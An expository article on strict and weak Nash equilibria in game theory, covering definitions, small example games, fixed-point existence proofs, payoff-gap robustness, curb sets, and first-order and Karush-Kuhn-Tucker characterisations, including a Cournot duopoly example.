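# Strict and weak Nash equilibria: definitions, fixed-point and first-order characterisations, and existence

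## Games, best responses and the two kinds of equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a list of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. The equilibrium is strict if any player who switched alone would do worse, and weak if some player could switch alone and do just as well.

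The theory covers situations as varied as firms setting prices, candidates deciding how much to spend on a campaign, and animals deciding how long to hold out in a fight over prey (Osborne 2002, in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*). In the basic model, each player chooses once, without knowing the others' choices.

A finite game has players 1, …, n. Each player i has a finite set Aᵢ of actions, or pure strategies, and a payoff function uᵢ that attaches a number to every combination a = (a₁, …, aₙ) of actions. A mixed strategy sᵢ is a probability distribution over Aᵢ, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single action. The support of sᵢ is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. Players randomise independently, so the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, and player i's expected payoff is

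uᵢ(s) = Σₐ s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ(aₙ) × uᵢ(a),

with the sum running over all combinations a. While players keep to pure strategies, the payoffs only have to rank the outcomes. Once anyone mixes, their sizes count too.

Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, describes two interpretations of a mixed strategy sᵢ. Player i may actually randomise, or i may have a definite action in mind, with sᵢ describing what the other players believe about i's choice. The second interpretation assumes that all of i's opponents hold the same belief about i.

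Now write s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. A best response to s₋ᵢ is a strategy that gives player i the highest payoff available against it. There is always at least one and there may be many. A Nash equilibrium is a profile s* (a profile is one strategy per player) in which everyone's strategy is a best response to the rest:

uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy tᵢ.

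A strict equilibrium replaces the weak inequality with a strong one:

uᵢ(s*) > uᵢ(tᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy tᵢ other than s*ᵢ.

In a strict Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best response to the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is weak if at least one player could switch to another strategy and get the same payoff, given what the others play.

### Three small games

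In matching pennies, two people each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the sides match and pays player 2 a dollar if they differ. Player 1 chooses the row, and player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell one player would rather switch, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. To find the mixed equilibrium, let player 2 show heads with probability q. Player 1 then earns an average of 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q exceeds 1/2, player 1's only best response is heads. Player 2's only best response to heads is tails, which would make q zero, a contradiction. The same argument rules out a q below 1/2. So q must be 1/2, and player 2 will mix only if player 1 also shows heads half the time. This equilibrium is the game's only one, and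 it is weak because every strategy earns an average of 0 against an opponent who shows heads half the time.

The next game is a coordination game. In Osborne's story, two people want to go to a concert together, and both prefer Bach to Stravinsky.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are strict. A player who deviates alone from (A,A) loses 2, and one who deviates alone from (B,B) loses 1. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3. If the other player chooses A with probability q, the expected payoff is 2q from A and 1 − q from B, and these are equal at q = 1/3. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy, and each expects 2/3, less than at either pure equilibrium. There are no other equilibria, because A is the only best response when q is above 1/3 and B is the only one when q is below 1/3.

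Each player gives the better action, A, the smaller probability because the mixture has to leave the other player indifferent. A match at A gives twice the payoff of a match at B, so A and B have the same expected payoff when the other player chooses A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The equilibrium is weak because every strategy has an expected payoff of 2/3 against this mixture.

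The third example, call it game W, appears in Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let player 1 choose T with probability p and player 2 choose L with probability q. Each player's expected payoff is then pq. If q is positive, player 1's only best response is T, and player 2's only best response to T is L, which gives (T,L). If q is zero, player 1 gets 0 from either action, but any positive p would make L player 2's only best response, so p must also be zero, which gives (B,R). These are the only two equilibria. (T,L) is strict because a player who switches actions alone loses 1. (B,R) is weak because a player who switches alone still gets 0, so a weak equilibrium need not involve randomising.

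Nor does a pure equilibrium guarantee that the game has a strict one somewhere. Osborne gives this example:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

(T,L) is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and player 1 would do equally well playing B against L. If player 1 plays T with probability p and B otherwise, player 2 gets p from L, p from R and 1 − p from M, so L remains a best response as long as p is at least 1/2. Every such mixture together with L is therefore an equilibrium, and these equilibria form a line segment with (T,L) at one end.

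### Why a strict equilibrium is pure

None of the mixed equilibria above is strict, and in a finite game none could be. The proof takes three lines.

1. The payoff from a mixed strategy sᵢ is an average of the payoffs from the actions in its support, weighted by their probabilities.
2. If sᵢ is a best response, no action pays more than this average, so none in the support can pay less either, or the average would come out lower. Every action in the support is therefore itself a best response.
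3. If the support contains two actions, each of them is a best response different from sᵢ, so sᵢ is not the only one and the equilibrium is not strict.

The second line is the key step. Harsanyi (1973) states it in a parenthesis in *Oddness of the Number of Equilibrium Points*, where he calls the support the "carrier". The converse is false, as (B,R) in game W shows.

Averaging also makes strictness easy to check. If every alternative action gives a player a lower payoff than the equilibrium action, so does every mixture that includes an alternative, so mixed deviations need no separate test. In a game where player i has mᵢ actions, a pure profile is strict exactly when (m₁ − 1) + … + (mₙ − 1) strict inequalities hold, which means two comparisons per cell in a two-by-two table.

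Each of these comparisons holds the other players' actions fixed. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call two games strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs in the two games differ by an amount that depends only on the opponent's action. Such a difference does not affect best responses, so it cannot make a strict equilibrium weak or a weak one strict. Whether an equilibrium is strict is therefore a separate matter from how high its payoffs are. Suppose that in the coordination game player 1 receives an extra 10 whenever player 2 chooses B. Player 1 now gets 11 at (B,B) and still gets 2 at (A,A), but (A,A) is as strict as before because player 1 cannot obtain the extra 10 by changing their own action.

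The rule that strict equilibria are pure has one technical exception, which comes from duplicate strategies. Suppose player 1 can end a game by choosing Out, or choose In and later pick up or down. A strategy has to specify both decisions, so the table of the game contains both "Out, then up" and "Out, then down", although the second decision is never reached. Read literally, the definition would rule out any strict equilibrium in which player 1 chooses Out, because the table lists the same behaviour twice.

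*On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine, 1987) avoids this by requiring the best response to be unique only *up to equivalent strategies*. Two strategies of a player are equivalent if they give every player the same payoffs whatever the others do. Under that definition a mixture of the two Out plans can form part of a strict equilibrium, which is the exception. One can also remove the exception by merging duplicates into a single strategy before applying the definition.

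This allowance is narrow because the payoffs must be equal "whatever the others do". In game W, T and B give the same payoff against R but not against L, so they are not equivalent, and (B,R) is weak under either definition. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that the player's own earlier move must make the later choice irrelevant. When no new competitor ever opens, a shop has several plans for reacting to one that all give it the same payoff. But the competitor made those plans irrelevant by staying out, so if they would lead to different payoffs after an entry, the tie counts and the equilibrium is weak.

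### Two meanings of "strong"

Some of the terminology has changed since the older papers. Harsanyi calls an equilibrium "strong" when each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies, and "weak" otherwise. Van Damme, Osborne and most later writers call his strong equilibrium strict. "Weak" has kept its meaning, though Osborne prefers "nonstrict". Harsanyi also defines a "quasi-strong" equilibrium, now called quasi-strict, in which players may have several pure best responses but play all of them with positive probability.

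Robert Aumann had already given the phrase "strong equilibrium point" another meaning, and Harsanyi says in a footnote that he is departing from it. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, refers to "strong equilibrium points" in connection with his earlier article on repeated play. Moreno and Wooders (1996) trace the notion to his 1959 work and describe it as requiring that no coalition of players can improve on the agreement by deviating from it together. The textbook chapter *Alternative Concepts* defines a profile as strong if no group of players could jointly change their strategies, while everyone else's stay fixed, and make every member of the group strictly better off. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, instead assumes that there are no coalitions and that each participant acts independently.

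The prisoner's dilemma separates the two meanings. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can stay quiet or inform on the other.

| | Quiet | Inform |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Inform** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only equilibrium is (Inform, Inform). It is strict, since a suspect who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is not strong in Aumann's sense, since the two suspects could switch to Quiet together and get 2 each. (B,B) in the coordination game is also strict but not strong. An equilibrium can also be strong without being strict. If every player's payoff is always 0, every profile is a weak equilibrium that no coalition can improve on.

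### What Nash's theorem leaves out

Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. This equilibrium is guaranteed to satisfy only the weak inequality. No such general result can hold for strict equilibria, because matching pennies has none. *Alternative Concepts* considers the strict notion less useful because it lacks a general existence theorem.

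Games with no strict equilibrium are not rare. Van Damme reports a 1970 calculation by Dresher that a large game with randomly drawn payoffs has a pure-strategy equilibrium with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. If the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero, so these pure equilibria are strict and the remaining games, more than a third, have no strict equilibrium.

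What does strictness add to an equilibrium, beyond the fact that no player gains by deviating? And how can strict equilibria help in a game that has none, where every equilibrium leaves some player indifferent between their strategy and another?

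## Strict equilibria as fixed points of the best response

A single map describes both kinds of equilibrium. For a profile s, let Bᵢ(s) be the set of player i's best responses to the others' strategies in s. Let B(s) be the set of profiles that combine such best responses, one for each player:

B(s) = B₁(s) × … × Bₙ(s).

The map that takes s to B(s) is the best-response correspondence. Mathematicians say "correspondence" when the value of a map is a set rather than a point. (B(s) has nothing to do with the action B in the examples.) A profile is a Nash equilibrium if each of its strategies is a best response to the rest, which means that

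s ∈ B(s).

It is strict if nobody has any other best response, which van Damme writes as

{s} = B(s).

Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a fixed point of the correspondence, meaning that it belongs to its own image. A strict equilibrium is the only point in its image.

In the coordination game, the image of (A,A) contains only (A,A), and the image of (B,B) contains only (B,B). At the mixed equilibrium, both players are indifferent between all their strategies, so the image is the entire set of profiles, including the equilibrium. The same is true of (B,R) in game W. Since Bᵢ(s) consists of player i's pure best responses and all mixtures of them, B(s) contains either one pure profile or infinitely many profiles.

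### Nash's two existence proofs

Both of Nash's proofs rest on Brouwer's theorem that any continuous function from a nonempty, closed, bounded, convex set in finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point, a point that the function maps to itself. The set S of all mixed-strategy profiles meets these conditions. In a two-by-two game, S is a square whose coordinates are each player's probability of playing their first strategy.

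The difficulty is that the best response is not a continuous function. In matching pennies, player 2's best response jumps from tails to heads when player 1's probability of showing heads falls below 1/2. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Brouwer's result to maps whose values are sets. Let Φ assign a subset of S to each point of S, and suppose that

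- every Φ(x) is non-empty, closed and convex, and
- the graph of Φ is closed: if xₖ → x and yₖ → y, with yₖ in Φ(xₖ) for every k, then y is in Φ(x).

Then some point x belongs to Φ(x). Brouwer's theorem is the special case in which every Φ(x) is a single point.

Kakutani's proof approximates Φ by ordinary functions. He cuts a simplex (a triangle, or its counterpart in another dimension) into small simplices, picks a point of Φ(x) at each corner x, and fills in the values between corners linearly. The result is a continuous function, so it has a fixed point. He repeats this with ever finer cuts and takes a limit x₀ of the fixed points. Each fixed point is a weighted average of the values picked at the corners around it, and these corners also approach x₀. Because Φ has a closed graph, the limits of the picked values belong to Φ(x₀). Because Φ(x₀) is convex, it also contains their weighted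 average, which is x₀. A short corollary extends the theorem to any closed, bounded, convex set. Games require this extension because S is a product of simplices.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, applied this theorem to the best-response correspondence, on a suggestion from David Gale. He says that one profile "counters" another if each of its strategies is a best response to the other profile, so an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. The conditions are easy to check:

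1. B(s) is non-empty because each player has finitely many actions, and one of them must pay at least as much as the rest.
2. It is convex because a mixture of two best responses earns the same highest payoff as each of them.
3. The graph is closed because payoffs are continuous. If yₖ does at least as well as any alternative against xₖ for every k, the limit of the yₖ does at least as well as any alternative against the limit of the xₖ.

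In matching pennies, the second condition fills the gap where player 2's best response jumps between heads and tails. When player 1 shows heads exactly half the time, every mixture of heads and tails is a best response for player 2, so the graph has no gap at that point.

A year later Nash published a second proof, which he considered a considerable improvement because it uses Brouwer's theorem directly. It replaces the best response with a continuous function T that shifts probability toward actions that would pay more than the player's current strategy. For each action a of player i, let

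gᵢ(a) = max{0, uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)}

be the gain from switching to a, counted as zero if the switch would not help. T then gives a the new probability

s′ᵢ(a) = (sᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b)),

where the sum runs over all of i's actions. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take the coordination game and let both players choose A with probability 1/2. A then pays 1, B pays 1/2 and the current mixture pays 3/4. Switching to A would gain 1/4 and switching to B would gain nothing, so the new probability of A is

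(0.5 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

Another step raises the probability of A to about 0.70. If both players instead start with A at probability 0.2, B is the better action and the probability of A falls to about 0.185. At 1/3, switching to either action gains nothing, so T leaves the mixture unchanged.

The fixed points of T are exactly the Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium all the gains are zero, so T leaves the strategies unchanged. Conversely, suppose that T leaves s unchanged. At least one of the actions that player i uses has a payoff no higher than i's average, so its gain is zero. T divides the probability of that action by 1 + Σ_b gᵢ(b). The probability stays the same only if the sum is zero, which means that no action would improve on i's strategy. This holds for every player, so s is an equilibrium.

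Neither proof distinguishes strict equilibria from weak ones. In the coordination game T has three fixed points, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees only at least one. The argument can even lead to a weak equilibrium in a game that has strict ones. Nash uses the same T to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that is invariant under the game's symmetries. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Both (A,B) and (B,A) are strict equilibria, but neither is symmetric because the players choose different actions. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/2, and this equilibrium is weak.

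### Why no such theorem yields strict equilibria

No method can assign to every finite game a continuous function from S to itself whose fixed points are exactly the strict equilibria. The method would fail for matching pennies, which has no strict equilibrium, because every continuous function from S to itself has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The same argument, with Kakutani's theorem in place of Brouwer's, rules out any method that uses set-valued maps satisfying Kakutani's conditions.

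The words "for every finite game" matter here. If a game has a strict equilibrium k, a suitable function does exist. Let d(s) be the distance from s to the nearest strict equilibrium, and let

F(s) = s + c × d(s) × (k − s),

with c > 0 small enough that c × d(s) never exceeds 1. F moves every other profile part of the way toward k and leaves the strict equilibria in place. But one has to know k in order to write F down, so F is no help in proving that k exists.

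The obstacle for strict equilibria is thus that a game may have none. Their set is always closed, since a finite game has only finitely many pure profiles. Quasi-strict equilibria face a different obstacle. Hansen and Nie (2026) point out in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* that the set of quasi-strict equilibria may not be closed, while the fixed-point sets in Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems always are.

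Existence proofs often construct approximate solutions and pass to a limit, as Kakutani does, and strict inequalities can become equalities in the limit. If xₖ > 0 for every k, the limit is at least 0 but may equal 0. Suppose (B,R) in game W gives both players a payoff of 1/k instead of 0. Then (B,R) is strict for every k, because a player who deviates alone loses 1/k. In the limit this loss is 0, so (B,R) is still an equilibrium, but only a weak one.

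### The payoff gap

How strict an equilibrium is can be measured by the smallest loss that deters a deviation. For a strict equilibrium s*, define the payoff gap as

Δ = min [uᵢ(s*) − uᵢ(a, s*₋ᵢ)],

where the minimum runs over all players i and all actions a other than i's equilibrium action. Δ is positive because it is the smallest of finitely many positive numbers. In the coordination game it is 2 at (A,A) and 1 at (B,B).

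The gap Δ determines how much payoffs can change while s* is guaranteed to remain a strict equilibrium. As in Dán, the distance between two games with the same players and actions is the largest difference between corresponding payoffs. If this distance is less than η, a player's equilibrium payoff falls by less than η and the payoff from a deviation rises by less than η. The loss from deviating was at least Δ, so it is still more than Δ − 2η. If η is at most Δ/2, the loss remains positive and s* is still strict.

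Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, use this argument for games between large populations, where payoffs depend on the share of each population that uses each strategy. They let each payoff change by less than a quarter of the gap, which leaves more than half of the gap. The equilibrium would stay strict even if each payoff changed by anything less than half the gap.

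In the coordination game, (A,A) therefore stays strict if every payoff changes by less than 1, and (B,B) stays strict if every payoff changes by less than 1/2. These limits cannot be raised. For example, if player 1's payoff at (B,B) falls from 1 to 1/2 and player 1's payoff from A against B rises from 0 to 1/2, then player 1 is indifferent between A and B when player 2 plays B, so (B,B) is weak.

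A weak equilibrium has no such margin. Dán compares game W with a copy in which both players get −ε instead of 0 at (B,R). However small ε is, player 1 does better with T against R, so (B,R) is no longer an equilibrium and only (T,L) remains. Nash listed game W among his examples in 1951 and called its weak equilibrium "an example of instability".

Any Nash equilibrium, even a weak one, remains an approximate equilibrium when payoffs change slightly. As *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) notes, if payoffs change by at most ε, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. The factor of two arises as before, because the equilibrium payoff and the deviation payoff can move in opposite directions.

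In a finite game, an equilibrium remains an equilibrium under every sufficiently small payoff change if and only if it is strict. The argument above proves the "if" direction. For the converse, if an equilibrium is weak, some player i has a pure best response a that i's strategy does not play with certainty. Adding a tiny amount to i's payoff from a, whatever the others do, makes a the only best response, so i's old strategy is no longer optimal. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game fails in this way, although a new equilibrium appears close by. If (A,A) pays 2.1 to both players instead of 2, the equilibrium probability of A moves from 1/3 to about 0.323, while (A,A) and (B,B) remain equilibria.

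Finiteness is essential here. Suppose a single player chooses any number x between 0 and 1 and receives x. The only best choice is x = 1, but a choice of 0.999 loses just 0.001, and choices still closer to 1 lose even less. There is no smallest loss, so there is no positive payoff gap. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, use a construction that in this case changes the payoff to

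x − ε × exp(2(x − 1)/ε).

No payoff changes by more than ε, but the slope at x = 1 changes from 1 to −1, so the player does better by choosing a slightly lower number. With ε = 0.01, the best choice is about 0.9965. Lotidis and colleagues show that, in the games with a continuum of actions that they study, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can upset any equilibrium. They therefore measure the distance between such games by the slopes of the payoff functions instead of their values.

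### When opponents sometimes deviate

Strict equilibria also tolerate some uncertainty about what the others will do. Suppose that player i's opponents play their equilibrium actions with probability 1 − δ and some other combination with probability δ. Against the equilibrium actions, i's own equilibrium action beats any alternative by at least Δ. Against other combinations an alternative may do better. Let D be the most by which any alternative can beat an equilibrium action, or zero if none ever does. The equilibrium action's average advantage is then at least

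(1 − δ)Δ − δD,

which is positive as long as δ < Δ/(Δ + D).

At (A,A) in the coordination game, Δ is 2. If the other player chooses B, the payoff from B is 1 higher than the payoff from A, so D is 1 and the limit on δ is 2/3. At (B,B), Δ is 1 and D is 2, so the limit is 1/3. Both limits agree with the earlier result that the best response changes where the other player's probability of A is 1/3.

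| Equilibrium | Payoff gap | Stays strict if every payoff changes by less than | Own action stays the only best response if the other player deviates with probability below |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (B,B) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With more than two players, δ is the probability that at least one opponent deviates. If each opponent deviates with probability at most e, then δ is at most (n − 1)e, so keeping this bound fixed as n grows requires a smaller e.

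The best-response correspondence satisfies B(s) = {s*} for every profile s close enough to a strict equilibrium s*, so it is constant near s*. It is not constant near the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, because even the slightest change in one player's probability makes the other strictly prefer A or B.

Sun and Guo build a refinement on this kind of persistence because a firm or a public body may slightly misestimate how many people use each strategy. They call an equilibrium state-robust if its strategies remain best responses at every nearby distribution. Every strict equilibrium is state-robust. When payoffs are linear in the population shares, every state-robust equilibrium is also strict, except in a set of games with measure zero.

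The exceptions show that this persistence is not the same thing as strictness. Basu and Weibull (1991), in *Strategy subsets closed under rational behavior*, give a small game that contains one:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

(T,L) is weak because player 1 gets 1 from either action against L. But if player 2 plays R with any positive probability, T is player 1's only best response, and L is player 2's only best response whenever player 1 plays T with positive probability. T and L therefore remain best responses after small deviations by either player. A small payoff change can still destroy the equilibrium, since raising player 1's payoff at (B,L) from 1 to 1.01 makes B the only best response to L.

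### Sets closed under rational behaviour

Since a game may have no strict equilibrium, Basu and Weibull look for *sets* of actions with a similar property. Choose a non-empty set Xᵢ of actions for each player, and let X be the set of all combinations of these actions. Suppose every player is sure that the others will stay within X but may be unsure what they will do there. Let β(X) contain all combinations of pure best responses to such beliefs. The set X is closed under rational behaviour, or "curb" for short, if

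β(X) ⊆ X.

If players expect one another to stay within a curb set, no action outside it is a best response for anyone. A curb set X is "tight" if β(X) = X, so that every action in X is also a best response to some belief about play within X.

A single pure profile s forms a curb set exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. The only belief concentrated on {s} is that the others will play their parts of s. Each player has at least one pure best response to that belief, so β({s}) is not empty. If {s} is a curb set, β({s}) lies inside {s} and therefore equals it, so each player's action in s is the only best response. Conversely, if s is strict, then β({s}) = {s}, so {s} is a curb set.

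Unlike strict equilibria, curb sets exist in every finite game, because the set of all action profiles is itself a curb set. Every finite game therefore also has a minimal curb set, meaning one that contains no smaller curb set. A minimal curb set is always tight, because if it contained an action that was not a best response to any belief over the set, removing that action would leave a smaller curb set. Restricting beliefs in this way cannot create new best responses.

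Each curb set X also contains the support of some Nash equilibrium. If the players are restricted to the actions in X, the smaller game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. This profile is also an equilibrium of the original game, because all best responses to beliefs on X lie in X, so no action outside X can do better.

The coordination game has two minimal curb sets, one for each strict equilibrium. In game W the only minimal curb set is {T} × {L}. Any curb set that contains B and R must also contain T and L, because T is a best response to R and L is a best response to B, so no minimal curb set contains the weak equilibrium (B, R). In matching pennies the only curb set is the whole game.

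A minimal curb set can be larger than the support of the equilibrium inside it. Basu and Weibull's example is the following game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **M** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 6, 2 | 0, 3 |

In the game's only equilibrium, player 1 plays T with probability 2/3 and M with probability 1/3, and player 2 plays L with probability 1/4. T and M each give player 1 an expected payoff of 1.75, while B gives 1.5, so player 1 does not use B. But player 2 is indifferent between L and R, and if the probability of L rises above 1/3, B becomes player 1's only best response. The only curb set therefore contains every strategy in the game. Basu and Weibull see no good reason to exclude B, even if the players can talk beforehand.

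Another of their games has a strict equilibrium in one corner and a larger curb set beside it:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

Both {T} × {L} and {M, B} × {C, R} are minimal. Within the second set, one player always wants to switch, as in matching pennies, and the only equilibrium there is a weak one with equal probabilities. Both players get at least 2 in every cell of that set but only 1 at the strict equilibrium. Basu and Weibull think that players who could talk beforehand would more likely agree on the larger set, which they could do without settling which action each will take.

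Van Damme is not completely convinced by the usual argument for requiring a set to contain every best response, which is that a player might choose any of them, so the others should allow for each. His objection is that some best responses are worse than others. In the two-by-two game above, {T} × {L} is not a curb set, because B is also a best response to L. But T does as well as B against L and better against R, so a cautious player would have no reason to choose B. Basu and Weibull therefore also define a weaker condition that ignores weakly dominated actions, meaning those for which some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. {T} × {L} satisfies that condition, although (T,L) is not strict.

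## First-order and second-order conditions for strictness

The first and second derivatives of the payoffs give another way to tell strict equilibria from weak ones. At an equilibrium, no small feasible change in a player's strategy raises that player's payoff to first order while the others' strategies stay fixed, and the second derivatives often show whether some nearby strategy does equally well. The first-order test alone separates strict equilibria from weak ones in finite games, but not in games with a continuum of actions.

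### The variational inequality in finite games

In what follows x stands for a profile, so that the same formulas serve for mixed strategies and for numerical actions. In a finite game, let vᵢ(x) be the list of payoffs that player i's pure strategies earn against the others' strategies in x. Player i's expected payoff is then

uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) · xᵢ,

where the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Since vᵢ(x) does not depend on i's own probabilities, it is also the gradient of uᵢ with respect to xᵢ, that is, the list of its partial derivatives.

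If player i alone switches from xᵢ* to xᵢ, i's payoff changes by exactly vᵢ(x*) · (xᵢ − xᵢ*). At a Nash equilibrium none of these changes is positive. Joining the players' lists into one long vector v(x*) and adding up gives

v(x*) · (x − x*) ≤ 0 for every profile x.

This condition is a variational inequality. Although x may differ from x* in every player's strategy, the payoffs in v(x*) stay fixed at x*, so the product is the sum of what each player would gain by deviating alone. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds for every x. If x differs from x* only in player i's strategy, the other players' terms are zero, and the remaining term shows that i cannot gain by deviating. So x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the inequality holds for every x.

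It is a strict equilibrium exactly when

v(x*) · (x − x*) < 0 for every profile x other than x*.

If x* is strict, every player whose strategy differs between x and x* contributes a loss, and there is at least one such player. The converse again follows by changing one player's strategy at a time. *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) proves both characterisations.

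In the coordination game, let p and q be the two players' probabilities of choosing A. At (A,A), each player's payoff list is (2, 0), and the product is −2(1 − p) − 2(1 − q), which is zero only when p = q = 1. At the mixed equilibrium, each list is (2/3, 2/3), and the product is zero for every profile. The same is true at (B,R) in game W, where both lists are (0, 0).

At a strict equilibrium with payoff gap Δ, a player who moves probability r away from the equilibrium action loses at least Δ × r. The loss is therefore at least proportional to the size of the deviation, which need not be true when actions are continuous.

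Mertikopoulos and Zhou add a third equivalent condition, in which the payoffs come from x instead of x*: a profile of a finite game is a strict equilibrium exactly when v(x) · (x − x*) < 0 for every other x close enough to x*. Near a strict equilibrium, payoffs thus favour a return to it even after several players have moved. For (A,A) the product is

(1 − p)(1 − 3q) + (1 − q)(1 − 3p),

which is negative whenever p and q both exceed 1/3, except at (A,A). For the mixed equilibrium it is 6(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3). This is positive if both players choose A slightly too often, and each of them then gains by choosing A more often still.

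### One multiplier for each action

A player in a finite game maximises expected payoff under two constraints: probabilities cannot be negative, and they must add up to 1. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions turn such a problem into a system of equations and inequalities by giving each constraint a number of its own, called a multiplier. A profile x* is a Nash equilibrium exactly when there are numbers λᵢ and μᵢ(a) such that, for every player i and every action a,

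- uᵢ(a, x*₋ᵢ) + μᵢ(a) = λᵢ,
- xᵢ*(a) ≥ 0, μᵢ(a) ≥ 0 and xᵢ*(a) × μᵢ(a) = 0,
- the probabilities xᵢ*(a) add up to 1 over i's actions.

If we multiply the first equation by xᵢ*(a) and sum over i's actions, the terms with μᵢ(a) drop out, leaving uᵢ(x*) = λᵢ. So λᵢ is player i's equilibrium payoff, and μᵢ(a) is the amount i would lose by switching to a. The product condition means that players use only actions that involve no loss.

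The equilibrium is strict exactly when each player has a single action with a zero multiplier, since that action is then the only best response. The payoff gap is the smallest positive multiplier. The values for player 1 in the earlier examples are as follows.

| Equilibrium | λ₁ | Probabilities of the two actions | Multipliers of the two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A), coordination game | 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
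| (B,B), coordination game | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Mixed, coordination game | 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 0 |
| (B,R), game W | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, action T's probability and multiplier are both zero. Strict complementarity rules out this combination, and an equilibrium is quasi-strict exactly when it satisfies strict complementarity.

*Strongly Stable Equilibrium Points of N-Person Noncooperative Games* uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions to describe equilibria as the zeros of a piecewise smooth map. One can build such a map by combining each action's probability and multiplier into a single number z. The probability is then max(z, 0) and the multiplier is max(−z, 0), so the equations are smooth except where some z is zero, as it is for T at (B,R).

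The article calls an equilibrium strongly stable if, roughly, it changes continuously and uniquely when payoffs change a little. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this in terms of the map's derivatives. A strict equilibrium is the simplest example, because a small enough payoff change alters only the multipliers.

### Continuous actions and the Cournot duopoly

Now let each player i choose xᵢ from a closed, bounded, convex set, such as an interval of prices or quantities, and let vᵢ(x) be the gradient of i's payoff with respect to i's own action. The variational inequality still holds at every Nash equilibrium x*, because if vᵢ(x*) · (xᵢ − xᵢ*) were positive for some xᵢ, a short enough step from xᵢ* towards xᵢ would raise i's payoff.

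The converse needs an assumption about the shape of the payoffs. Suppose each player's payoff is concave in that player's own action, which means that its graph never rises above a tangent:

uᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x*) + vᵢ(x*) · (xᵢ − xᵢ*).

If the last term is never positive, no player can gain by deviating, so a solution of the variational inequality is a Nash equilibrium. If the last term is negative for every deviation, every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff, so the equilibrium is strict.

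The strict inequality is therefore still sufficient for strictness, but no longer necessary. In a finite game, a player's payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities, so a first-order term of zero means an exact tie. When the payoff is curved, a deviation with a first-order term of zero can still be strictly worse because of the second-order term.

The Cournot duopoly, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, gives a simple case. Two firms sell the same good. Firm i chooses a quantity qᵢ between 0 and 6, the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, and production is free, so firm i's profit is

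uᵢ = qᵢ(12 − q₁ − q₂).

Its derivative with respect to the firm's own quantity is 12 minus twice that quantity minus the other firm's quantity. At (4,4) this is 12 − 8 − 4 = 0 for both firms, so v(x*) · (x − x*) is zero for every x. But if one firm produces q while the other stays at 4, its profit is

q(8 − q) = 16 − (q − 4)².

Deviating from 4 to any other quantity q lowers the firm's payoff by (q − 4)², so the equilibrium is strict even though the first-order inequality holds with equality everywhere. But the loss from a small deviation is very small. A firm that produces 4.1 loses 0.01, and one that produces 4.01 loses 0.0001.

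Suppose instead that neither firm can produce more than 3. At (3,3) each firm's derivative is 12 − 6 − 3 = 3, so both would like to produce more but cannot. A firm that cuts its output by h loses 3h + h². The first-order inequality is strict, and the loss is at least 3h, so it is at least proportional to the deviation, as in a finite game.

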